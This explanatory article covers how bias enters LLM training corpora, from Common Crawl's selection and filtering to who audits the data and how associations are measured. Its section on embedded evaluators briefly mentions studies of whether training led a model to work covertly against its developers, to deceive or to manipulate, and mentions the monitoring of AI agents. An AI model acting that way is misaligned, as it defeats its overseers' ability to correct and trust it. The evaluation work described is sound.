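# Checking the training data of large language models for bias: how it is done, who does it, and why it is often neglected

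## From web pages to chatbot: where bias can enter

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train a model on trillions of words, many of them collected by software from the public web. Together, these words are the model's training corpus. The model learns grammar, facts and style from the corpus, but it also picks up imbalances, such as the scarcity of text in some languages, the jobs that web pages nearly always give to one sex, or a government's one-sided account of its own war. Checking training data for bias means looking for these imbalances in the corpus, finding out which ones persist in the finished model, and deciding what, if anything, to do about them.

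A corpus results from a long series of decisions, some made by people and many by automatic rules, and any of them can introduce bias. To follow a web page through these decisions, suppose a midwife in Kano, in northern Nigeria, runs a small website and uses it to answer readers' questions about pregnancy, mostly in Hausa with some English.

### How a page gets into the crawl

A crawler is a program that fetches a web page and follows its links to further pages. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own. Almost every other developer that describes its data uses Common Crawl, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which is based on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main engineer. Common Crawl is a small American nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its latest crawl, from November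 2026, holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl estimates that its archive supplies 70–90% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) of nearly all language models, but outsiders cannot check that figure for companies that keep their data secret. Mozilla Foundation research cited on Common Crawl's *About* page gives a narrower but firmer figure: at least 64% of 47 models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of the archive.

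Common Crawl cannot fetch everything. In August 2023 its database listed 25 billion addresses, and a monthly crawl stops at around three billion. To choose among them it has relied since 2017 on a score called harmonic centrality, which measures how close a domain (a site such as example.org) lies to all the others in the network of links:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links from domain y to domain x, and the sum runs over every other domain. A domain that links directly to x adds 1 to x's score, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no route to x adds nothing. Harmonic centrality treats all linking domains alike, whereas Google's PageRank gives extra weight to links from important ones. Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality is better at keeping out spam.

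Every page inherits the score of its domain. The crawler is more likely to visit sites with higher scores, and it takes more pages from them. The software then moves addresses up the queue if they are new or have not been fetched for a while, and works down the queue until the month's quota is full. This favours older sites, which have had longer to collect links. About half the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one. Common Crawl could raise the quota, but its director expects that collecting ten times as many pages would bring in lower-ranked pages and "more junk". The midwife's site, with perhaps a dozen links from other sites, is among those lower-ranked pages.

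The crawl still includes many small sites, though. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ranked the domains in the August 2026 crawl by PageRank and counted the pages with a usable amount of text. The top 1% of domains supplied about 29% of those pages. The other 99%, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, supplied the rest, with a median of between 9 and 28 pages each.

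Common Crawl also favours English because its machines are in the United States, and sites with several language versions tend to serve them the English one. The organisation has said that its data "has always been biased towards English content". It has asked volunteers to send in addresses of pages in other languages, and by September 2025 it had received over 4,700 from 67 people. Even with the further pages they lead to, these are few compared with the crawl's two billion pages.

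The archive's measured share of English depends on the counting method. Common Crawl's software labels each page with up to three languages. Visokay and colleagues estimate from those labels that 35.9% of usable pages in August 2026 were in English alone, 25.0% were in English and another language, 37.3% had no English, and 1.7% had no label. Common Crawl's published language tables count only the main language of each page. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) uses the archive's page counts to put English at 42.1%, Chinese at 5.6% and Arabic at 0.7%.

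Facebook and other large social networks have long blocked Common Crawl's crawler, and a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, now do too. Sites behind a paywall or login are probably also scarce in the archive, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a recent study of it. The archive therefore underrepresents both careful journalism and ordinary conversation. It also rarely includes PDF files, the format in which many governments and clinics publish.

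### How much of the new text is machine-written

A growing share of the text the crawler collects is written wholly or partly by AI. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through Open Pangram, a program that detects statistical patterns typical of AI writing. In July 2026 it flagged 10% of all pages. It flagged over a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is the best current figure for new English text.

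Pew's estimate may well be too low. Visokay and colleagues ran the same detector over 5.1 million pages, added a second detector for English, and corrected for the errors of both. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on 24% of all usable pages in August 2026, and on 32.8% of English pages. The English figure is about three times Pew's 10% for English pages of all ages. In tests, the detector caught about 72% of fully machine-written English, so correcting for missed text would raise Pew's figure only to about 14%, not enough to explain the gap. The two teams probably set different thresholds for flagging a page. On pages from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag is a false positive, Pew's setting flagged about 1% of .com pages, while the setting of Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages before correction. If the higher estimate is closer to the truth, the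 share among new English pages is well above a third.

Machine-written text matters for bias because it carries the habits of earlier models, including their skews, into the training data of later ones. It is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues put its share at 17.0% on pages without English, but this figure is less reliable because the detector caught only 36% of the machine-written text in a non-English test set.

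### From stored page to assistant

If the crawler does reach the midwife's site, it stores the raw code, which includes menus, scripts and cookie notices as well as the writing. The developer then uses a tool to extract the main text. A tool designed for the layout of news articles may keep the midwife's answer but discard the readers' questions below it, which are the most informal writing on the page.

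Most developers next use language identification programs to sort pages by language, and the most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl keep only English. Common Crawl's own program can identify 160 languages, a small fraction of those spoken, so a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none. A page that switches between Hausa and English may be sorted under either language or neither. In early 2026, Common Crawl and several partners released a test set covering 109 languages, so developers can at least measure how often such programs mislabel web text.

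The developer then removes duplicates, which include identical pages, repeated passages, and sometimes text that is only very similar. The rules for removing them determine how much weight repeated text has in the training data. If a developer combines many monthly crawls but removes duplicates only within each one, many copies of long-established sites remain, because the crawler keeps revisiting those sites.

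The text is then filtered, and Baack describes the usual methods. Simple rules might, for example, keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark. A blocklist drops any page that contains a listed word, so a list aimed at pornography can also remove pages about pregnancy. A quality classifier, a small model trained on text that someone has judged good, scores each page by its similarity to that text. For the Pile, a widely used corpus, the good text came from web addresses that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Each filter reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the list or picked the examples.

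Developers mix what remains of the crawl with sources they choose by hand, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and out-of-copyright books. The proportions themselves skew the data. A larger share of old books brings in more of the attitudes of their time, and a larger share of Wikipedia brings in more of the interests of its editors. Some mixtures also contain text that developers deliberately generate. According to Wilson and colleagues, such text made up around 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens on which Microsoft pretrained Phi-4.

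Now the training starts. In pretraining, the model reads the corpus and adjusts itself to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Every token has the same weight in the average, so a language with fifty times as many tokens as Hausa has roughly fifty times as much influence on the model. The formula is the same for true and false sentences, and for a slur in a novel and a slur in a threat.

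The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) describes the main techniques. People write tens of thousands of example answers for the model to imitate. Annotators compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. In a variant, the model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Bias can enter here because a few people's idea of a good answer, or the wording of one list, can affect every later conversation.

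### Kinds of corpus bias

The word "bias" covers several faults in a corpus, and they call for different checks.

Missing or thin representation means that a group, a place or a language hardly appears in the training data. In a review of recent research, Common Crawl cites work showing that languages of Northeast India, for example, are nearly absent from web-scale training data and that language models erase them. A search for offensive sentences would not detect this problem, because the problem is missing text.

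Stereotyped association depends on which words appear near each other. Text may mention women as often as men and still put "she" near "nurse" and "he" near "engineer". Researchers first showed the effect in word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words around it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) recounts that researchers could trace gender and racial biases in those numbers back to the corpus. Biases in modern models are much harder to trace because of the size of the corpora and the secrecy around them.

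Training data can be slanted toward one viewpoint when one side of a dispute supplies most of the text about it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides a rare measurement of who publishes the state-media pages in the English part of FineWeb, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl. Outlets under government control, as opposed to editorially independent ones, accounted for 38.6% of those pages in the May 2013 crawl and 64.3% in the August 2020 crawl. State media made up less than half a percent of FineWeb's pages in both crawls, and the figures describe who published the pages, not what was in them. But on a subject that few others cover, such as the domestic politics of a small country, state media could still supply most of a model's training text.

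Quality can also be uneven across languages and dialects. A language may seem to have plenty of pages when many of them are machine translations, lists of product names or text in another language. MADLAD-400, a Google corpus covering more than 400 languages, has this problem. Researchers working with its noisy text in six languages that have little written material online used translated, machine-generated text as their standard of good writing, according to a summary by Common Crawl. Similarly, a classifier trained on edited standard prose may mistake a dialect for bad writing.

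All of these are corpus bias, a skew in the text. Model bias is a skew in what the trained model writes or does, and the size of one is a poor guide to the size of the other. Suppose that 90 of every 100 sentences about a nurse in some corpus use "she". A model that has learned this proportion perfectly, and always picks the most likely word, will write "she" every time. Post-training might then teach it to write "they", which would reduce the count to zero without changing the corpus. A model can also pick up a bias in post-training that was not in its corpus. A finding about a corpus is therefore a reason to test the model, but it does not replace testing.

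### What "representative" could mean

Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, lists among the organisation's values that its dataset should be "representative of the open web". This is hard to check because nobody has a full list of the web to compare the dataset with, and estimates of the web's languages differ widely. W3Techs, a firm that surveys websites, finds English on 49.5% of them in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at about 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19%, and argues that surveys built on the most-visited sites lean towards the dominant European languages. W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, which may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Common Crawl's own counts do not settle the matter either because, as *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) observes, they describe the archive and do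 not model what the crawler is sampling.

One could aim instead to represent the world's people. Wilson and colleagues set the archive's page shares beside the shares of speakers:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

A developer would have to count each Arabic page about thirteen times as heavily as each English page to match the proportions of the two languages in the right-hand column. This would serve Arabic speakers as a group, but it would also give thirteen times as much influence to the relatively few people who publish in Arabic on the open web, and amplify their errors and omissions.

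A third possible aim is to match the corpus to the people who use the model. This is perhaps the most practical aim, and it seems right for a product with a narrow purpose, such as a tool for Brazilian tax lawyers, which should cover Brazilian tax law. For a general chatbot it is circular, because if the model writes poor Hausa, few Hausa speakers will use it, and a corpus matched to its users will then contain even less Hausa.

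These aims conflict, so no corpus can be neutral between them, and people who work with the data disagree about how selective to be. One side wants models to learn from what people actually write. Common Crawl takes a similar position when defending its archive. Its director told Baack that "ripping pages out of the internet" is the wrong way to change what a model does, and that any correction should be made at the point of use. Part of the reasoning is practical, since anyone who wants to measure hate speech needs a copy of it, and a model trained without abusive text may fail to recognise abuse. The other concern is power, because whoever removes text from the corpus decides, out of public view, which opinions and ways of speaking a very large number of users will encounter.

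The other side would train on deliberately selected data. Baack argues that Common Crawl's automatic discovery of pages already leaves out communities with little presence online, that the common filters are crude, and that developers who start from such data end up relying on post-training to contain the harm. Baack wants more curated crawling, with public involvement, and independent bodies dedicated to filtering the archive and openly revising the filters. Baack grants that this is difficult because what counts as harmful varies with place and time, so someone still has to decide what to exclude.

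The lack of unselected text weakens the case for treating training data as a mirror. By the time a page reaches a model, it has already been selected using a link score, a quota, a language detector and several filters, and a developer who wanted only what people write would now have to begin by screening out machine-written pages. The worry about power still stands, and it applies equally to the hidden choices in the pipeline. In practice, developers mix the approaches, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with either principle. BigScience, a research collaboration that set out in 2021 to build a carefully chosen multilingual corpus, still included a filtered portion of Common Crawl, partly because leaving it out would have made the resulting model hard to compare with earlier ones.

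## Who checks training data, and how much each can see

Whether anyone notices a skew in a corpus depends largely on who can open the files. A company's data team can read everything. Outsiders can see only what the company publishes, agrees to show an evaluator, or must hand over under a court order. Regulators rely mainly on disclosure rules, and the contractors who write and rate training examples see only the items they work on.

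### Developers' own data teams

A company's data team can search the raw pages, look through what each filter removed, and train small models with and without a particular source to measure its effect. Nobody outside the company can do all of this for a commercial model.

In 2023 Meta and Google published some of their counts from training data. Meta reported in its Llama 2 paper that, among documents with any of the pronouns on its list, about 51% had "he", "him" or a related form, and about 28% had "she" or "her". But "female" appeared in more documents than "male", perhaps because writers mention a person's sex more often when the person is a woman. "American" was by far the most common nationality and "Christian" the most common religion. Google's report on PaLM 2 also included counts of pronouns and identity terms.

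Counts like these let readers see a skew and ask what the company did about it, though they do not show how the text portrays anyone. Meta deliberately did very little about the skew. Its researchers kept filtering light to make the model more useful for recognising hate speech and to avoid accidentally erasing some groups, and no outside body could require them to choose differently.

The leading developers appear to have stopped publishing such counts. Their recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, typically give the results of bias tests on the finished model but describe the pretraining text only in general terms. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did say in its 2024 report on the V2 model that it had filtered out contentious text reflecting the values of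 particular regional cultures. It reported that the model then did slightly worse on a test of moral judgement built around American values. DeepSeek did not publish a list of what it removed, so outsiders cannot tell which cultures' values were filtered out.

### How much developers disclose

The best evidence on disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of the 20 indicators on training data, 12 cover how the company acquired the data, three cover how it processed them, and five cover the resulting corpus: its size, languages and subject areas, whether a third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could rebuild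 it from the description.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

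Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each earned their single point on data properties by stating the size of the corpus, so only IBM and possibly Writer published the mix of languages. That mix is about the first thing anyone would need to look for missing groups. At most two of the 13 companies reported giving a third party direct access to the data.

The companies' average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This was partly because the test got harder, as the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Only 7 of the 23 the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before.

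Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since IBM received full marks under the same law. The type of customer may matter too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Business customers may be better able than ordinary chatbot users to insist on answers.

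Low scores show only that companies have not published information, and they may still have checked their data. Data teams have to read samples to tune their filters, and some probably also count pronouns and nationalities. IBM attributes $4 million of the roughly $10 million cost of its Granite 3 8B model to data processing, but how much of that went into looking for social bias is unknown, as it is at other companies. None of the Index's 20 indicators covers this directly, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing it. If a company checks its data but doesn't publish the results, nobody else can repeat the check or find mistakes in it.

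### Open corpora, and what journalists found in one

The people who build an open corpus can see all of it, and so can everyone else. Such corpora are rarer than the popularity of "open" models might suggest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares 16 notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Most developers of open models release the weights, the numbers set during training, which let anyone run the model but not read its training text. One exception Mozilla describes is a Swiss public consortium that released its data and training code along with its model.

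Journalists have made good use of the available corpora. Google built one called C4 from a single month of Common Crawl, and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, later put a copy online. In April 2023 the Washington Post, working with researchers at the institute, published an analysis of the 15 million websites in C4. The journalists used categories from Similarweb, a web analytics company, but could not categorise roughly a third of the sites, mostly because they had disappeared. They ranked the remaining sites, about 10 million, by how many tokens each had supplied.

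Google's patent database ranked first and Wikipedia second, and half of the top ten were news outlets. Russia's state-backed RT ranked 65th and the right-wing American site Breitbart 159th. Of the 20 largest religious sites, 14 were Christian, two were Jewish and one was Muslim. A notorious source of pirated e-books ranked 190th. The Post also put a search box online, so the midwife in Kano could have checked whether C4 included the website. The search would have covered only the site's English pages, because C4 was built to exclude other languages.

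The Post's ranking, like the counts of state-media pages in FineWeb, shows who supplied the text but not its content. A Christian site may write about Islam fairly or unfairly. C4 was already four years old when the Post examined it. Google and Meta had trained earlier models on it, but no one could run the same analysis on the corpus behind ChatGPT. The findings were embarrassing, but no one had to change anything because of them.

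### Academic auditors and the case of LAION-5B

Academic auditors also depend on data that someone has released. The consequences are clearest in the case of LAION, which involves images as well as text. LAION is a nonprofit that a German high school teacher founded in 2021 to create open datasets. Its largest, LAION-5B, is a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. LAION took the links from Common Crawl and does not distribute the images.

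Abeba Birhane and colleagues audited LAION's collections twice. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) examined an early version with 400 million entries and found misogyny, pornography and harmful stereotypes. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) compared the captions in that version with those in the English part of LAION-5B, which has about two billion entries, and found that hateful and aggressive language was worse in the larger set. LAION had analysed its images before release, but not the captions.

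LAION responded to the first audit by discussing it in *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the larger dataset, and by approving the data for academic use only. It could not enforce this restriction, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes substantial commercial use. The paper also describes a person who found their own leaked medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. A member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible for removing them.

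A third audit, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), had much larger consequences. It searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the search relied partly on hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can find matches without looking at the pictures. The search found more than a thousand such images, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

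LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. It checked the links with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, and released a cleaned version at the end of August 2024 (LAION, 2024). 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that LAION had removed 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.6 million entries. An auditor who sampled 100,000 entries at random would have had less than a 4% chance of drawing even one of these links, so finding the material required access to the whole dataset as well as the hash lists.

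Thiel blamed the open release itself. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes Thiel as saying that a scrape of the entire internet "should have been confined to a research operation, if anything". This objection has some merit, because a public list of links can lead people to the abuse images as well as help auditors remove them. But a company that had scraped the same web pages and kept the result private would have escaped the audit, and the public would have no way to find out whether it had scanned its data against the same hash lists.

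Developers seem to have responded to outside scrutiny by disclosing less about their training data. Stability AI named LAION as a source for the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but for a 2024 version it mentioned only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* suggests that scrutiny of LAION and of companies like Stability AI may explain the change. Both organisations were also facing copyright suits, so the abuse findings were probably not the only reason.

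Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't necessarily stop people from using it. *Multimodal datasets* cites research on three image collections that researchers were still using months after their makers had retracted them. Hundreds of published papers relied on these collections. Birhane and colleagues therefore think that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards. They would rather see large institutions open their collections to auditors "in a thoughtful manner". Such vetted access would also partly address Thiel's concern, since auditors could search the data without everyone being able to download it.

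### Litigants

People who sue a developer can obtain data that the company would never publish, but they first need enough evidence to bring a case. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which authors alleged that ChatGPT was trained on pirated books. They had to rely on circumstantial evidence because OpenAI's datasets were secret. Authors suing Meta had an easier start because of public disclosures. The makers of the Pile, an open corpus, had stated that it contained 108 gigabytes of text from a collection of pirated books, and Meta had named that collection among its sources.

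During an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other, a process called discovery. OpenAI has let opposing lawyers search its training data on secured computers, under confidentiality rules. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, evidence from discovery showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The company settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, though it did not have to retrain or withdraw any model.

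No other outside checker has forced a developer to do as much as litigants have. But litigants look for evidence of a particular legal wrong, which so far has mostly been the copying of their own work. Lawyers searching a corpus for a client's novels have no reason to count how often it describes nurses as women, and even if they did, confidentiality rules would probably stop them from publishing the figure.

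### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators, which could in principle provide the vetted access that auditors of open data have asked for. Anthropic's main partner is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. This suggests that METR could see some training data, but it is not a promise that METR can search the pretraining corpus. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that METR's six researchers get roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, so how much of the corpus they can open probably depends on how much those teams can.

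The public may still learn little from such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Developers might well object to releasing details of a data recipe for the same reason. METR does have the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

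OpenAI has been more explicit about data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of what its four assessors may see, which includes "training and evaluation data" where an evaluation calls for it. What they plan to do with it is another matter:

- Apollo Research will use selected training data, among other evidence, to judge whether training encouraged the model to work covertly against its developers.
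- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model practises on graded tasks.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

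None of these projects, as announced, is a search for social bias in pretraining text. The choice of topics reflects what people in AI safety worry about most. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, recommended that such assessments prioritise the monitoring of AI agents inside companies, security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. These priorities are reasonable, but they mean that the outsiders with the closest access to the corpus leave it largely unexamined.

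That could change, as Anthropic was in early discussions in October with Hugging Face, which produced the FineWeb corpus and whose staff have plenty of experience examining web text. For now, evaluators' access depends on voluntary agreements, which companies can keep narrow. Researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's pilot fell far short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. An evaluator who found a serious bias in the corpus could publish the finding, subject to redaction, but could not make the company fix it.

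### The checkers compared

| Checker | Access | Power to compel a change | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's data team | The whole corpus, including discarded text | Can change the corpus if management agrees | Skews that nobody on the team thinks to look for |
| Maker of an open corpus | All of its own corpus | Can correct and reissue it, but cannot recall copies or trained models | What later developers add, remove or do with it |
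| Journalist | Released corpora | None beyond publicity | What the text says, as opposed to who published it |
| Academic auditor | Released corpora | None, though finding illegal material can prompt a withdrawal | The closed corpora behind most major chatbots |
| Litigant | Whatever a court makes the company hand over, usually in confidence | Strong: a court can award damages or order the destruction of files | Anything outside the legal claim, including most social bias |
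| Evaluator inside a company | Internal material that the company agrees to show, sometimes including training data | None beyond publication, which the company can redact | Pretraining text, because the work centres on how models behave |

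## Measuring bias in a corpus

An audit starts with a written question specific enough to answer by counting. "Is this corpus biased?" is too vague, but an auditor can count how often "nurse" appears near "she" and near "he", or check how much of the text labelled Hausa really is Hausa. The auditor also lists the groups the question concerns and states what result would be a problem. It is best to write all this down before looking at the data, because billions of pages allow thousands of comparisons, and some will look alarming by chance.

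Auditors usually use word lists to find mentions of social groups. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), for example, used pronouns for gender, the names of major religions, and racial terms followed by words such as "man" or "woman". Such lists find people only where a writer labels them. Writers often don't mention a race or religion that they take for granted, so a low count for "white man" is weak evidence about how many white men the corpus describes.

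### How big a sample must be

The next step is to draw a sample, since nobody can read the whole corpus. Reading 10 billion pages at a minute each, without a break, would take one person about 19,000 years. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl's full archive at more than 300 billion pages.

Suppose an auditor reads 300 pages drawn at random and finds nothing bad. If a share p of the corpus is bad, the chance of drawing 300 good pages in a row is

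(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of the pages in a corpus are bad, a random sample of 300 pages has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. A clean sample of that size therefore makes it unlikely that more than about 1% of the corpus is bad, but in a corpus of 10 billion pages, 1% is 100 million pages. In general, a clean sample of n pages puts the upper limit on the bad share at about 3/n. To lower that limit to one page in a million, an auditor would have to read three million pages without finding a bad one, which would take about 25 years of full-time work. Even then, the corpus could contain 10,000 bad pages.

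A simple random sample also tends to miss small groups. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Quality at a Glance* that a random sentence from mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, has a more than 63% chance of being in one of eight European languages. A language with one page in 10,000 would probably not appear in a sample of 300 pages. It is better to draw a separate sample for each group of interest, and to weight the results by group size only when someone needs a figure for the whole corpus. The auditor should also spread each sample over many sites, because 300 pages from three sites would mostly show what those sites are like.

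For larger numbers of pages, the choice is between human reading, scoring by a model and keyword search. Paying people $15 an hour to read 10 billion pages, at one minute each, would cost $2.5 billion. A small language model could score them for about $1 million, assuming 1,000 tokens per page and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. Keyword search is cheaper still. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable in 50 days on a single large machine. If such a machine rents for $10 an hour, that comes to $12,000, and each later search costs almost nothing.

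The cheapest methods capture the least of a text's meaning, so it makes sense to combine them with more expensive ones. An auditor can search the whole corpus for candidate pages, sort them with a model, and have people read a few hundred from each group.

### Counting and searching

The easiest things to count are sources, languages, dates and places. Elazar and colleagues built a toolkit for this, called What's In My Big Data, and used it to run sixteen analyses on ten corpora. The software splits a corpus among many processors and adds up their results. Google's own domain supplied over 5% of the documents in the English part of mC4. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. Duplicates affect every later count, because a stereotype on a page with a thousand copies counts a thousand times. Counting every copy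 is appropriate if the model will be trained on all of them, but not if the developer is going to remove the duplicates first.

Places are harder. A web address ending in .ng suggests Nigeria, but the midwife's site in Kano may well end in .com.

The toolkit searches with an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index of a book. By comparing two lists, the software can find every document with both "nurse" and "she". *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array instead, which handles phrases of any length. This works like copying out the corpus from every starting point to the end and sorting the copies alphabetically, except that the computer stores only the starting points. All the copies that begin with "the nurse said she" are then next to each other, so the computer can count them from the positions of the first and the last. Each step of the search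 halves the range, so searching 5 trillion tokens takes about 42 steps. Infini-gram covers that many tokens in four open corpora, and it counted phrases in one of them in under 20 milliseconds on average.

The infini-gram index is fast to search but takes up a lot of disk space, at seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the four corpora. Infini-gram mini compresses the text and index together to 44% of the size of the original text, but searches are slower. It covers the Pile, DCLM-baseline, and three complete Common Crawl crawls from early 2025, and anyone can search them through a public website. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take one machine 1,200 days, or 1,500 machines 19 hours. The three crawls are not limited to English, so the midwife could search them for a sentence in Hausa.

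OLMoTrace works in the other direction, from a model's answer back to the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer:

1. It finds each passage of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
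2. It keeps the passages made of the most unusual words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and drops the rest.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the question and the answer.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A missing match does not rule out the training data's influence either, because a model can learn a stereotype from thousands of sentences and express it in words that match none of them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how fragile exact matching is. When the researchers renamed the variables in computer code, OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, for passages longer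 than 15 tokens. Paraphrasing probably causes the same problem in prose. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) partly solves this by also matching words of similar meaning, in a corpus of over a trillion tokens. For example, a search for "nurses are gentle" could also find "nurses are kind".

### Measuring associations

Counting how often two words appear together is not enough, because common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this:

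PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The auditor divides the corpus into windows of, say, a few dozen words. Then p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, p(y) the share that contain y, and p(x, y) the share that contain both. If the two words occurred independently, p(x, y) would be about p(x)p(y), and PMI would be about 0. Each point above 0 doubles how often the words appear together relative to chance, and each point below 0 halves it.

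Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 windows, 2,000 of which contain "nurse":

| | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with the pronoun | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Windows shared with "nurse", expected by chance | 100 | 200 |
| Windows shared with "nurse", observed | 400 | 100 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 4 | ½ |
| PMI | 2 | −1 |

The expected count for "she" is 2,000 × 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 100. The two PMIs differ by 3, and 2³ is 8, so a window with "she" is eight times as likely to contain "nurse" as a window with "he" (0.8% against 0.1%). The ratio of the raw counts, 400 to 100, is only four because it doesn't adjust for "he" being twice as common as "she" in this corpus.

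The gap does not show that the nurses in the text are women. In "the nurse told her patient that she could go home", for example, "she" is probably the patient. It also does not show that the text is unfair. In a country where nine in ten nurses are women, a corpus in which 400 of 500 pronouns near "nurse" are "she" would, if anything, understate the real imbalance. PMI does not distinguish respectful sentences from insulting ones. It also measures the text rather than the model, although Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found that bias in the text and bias in the model tend to correlate.

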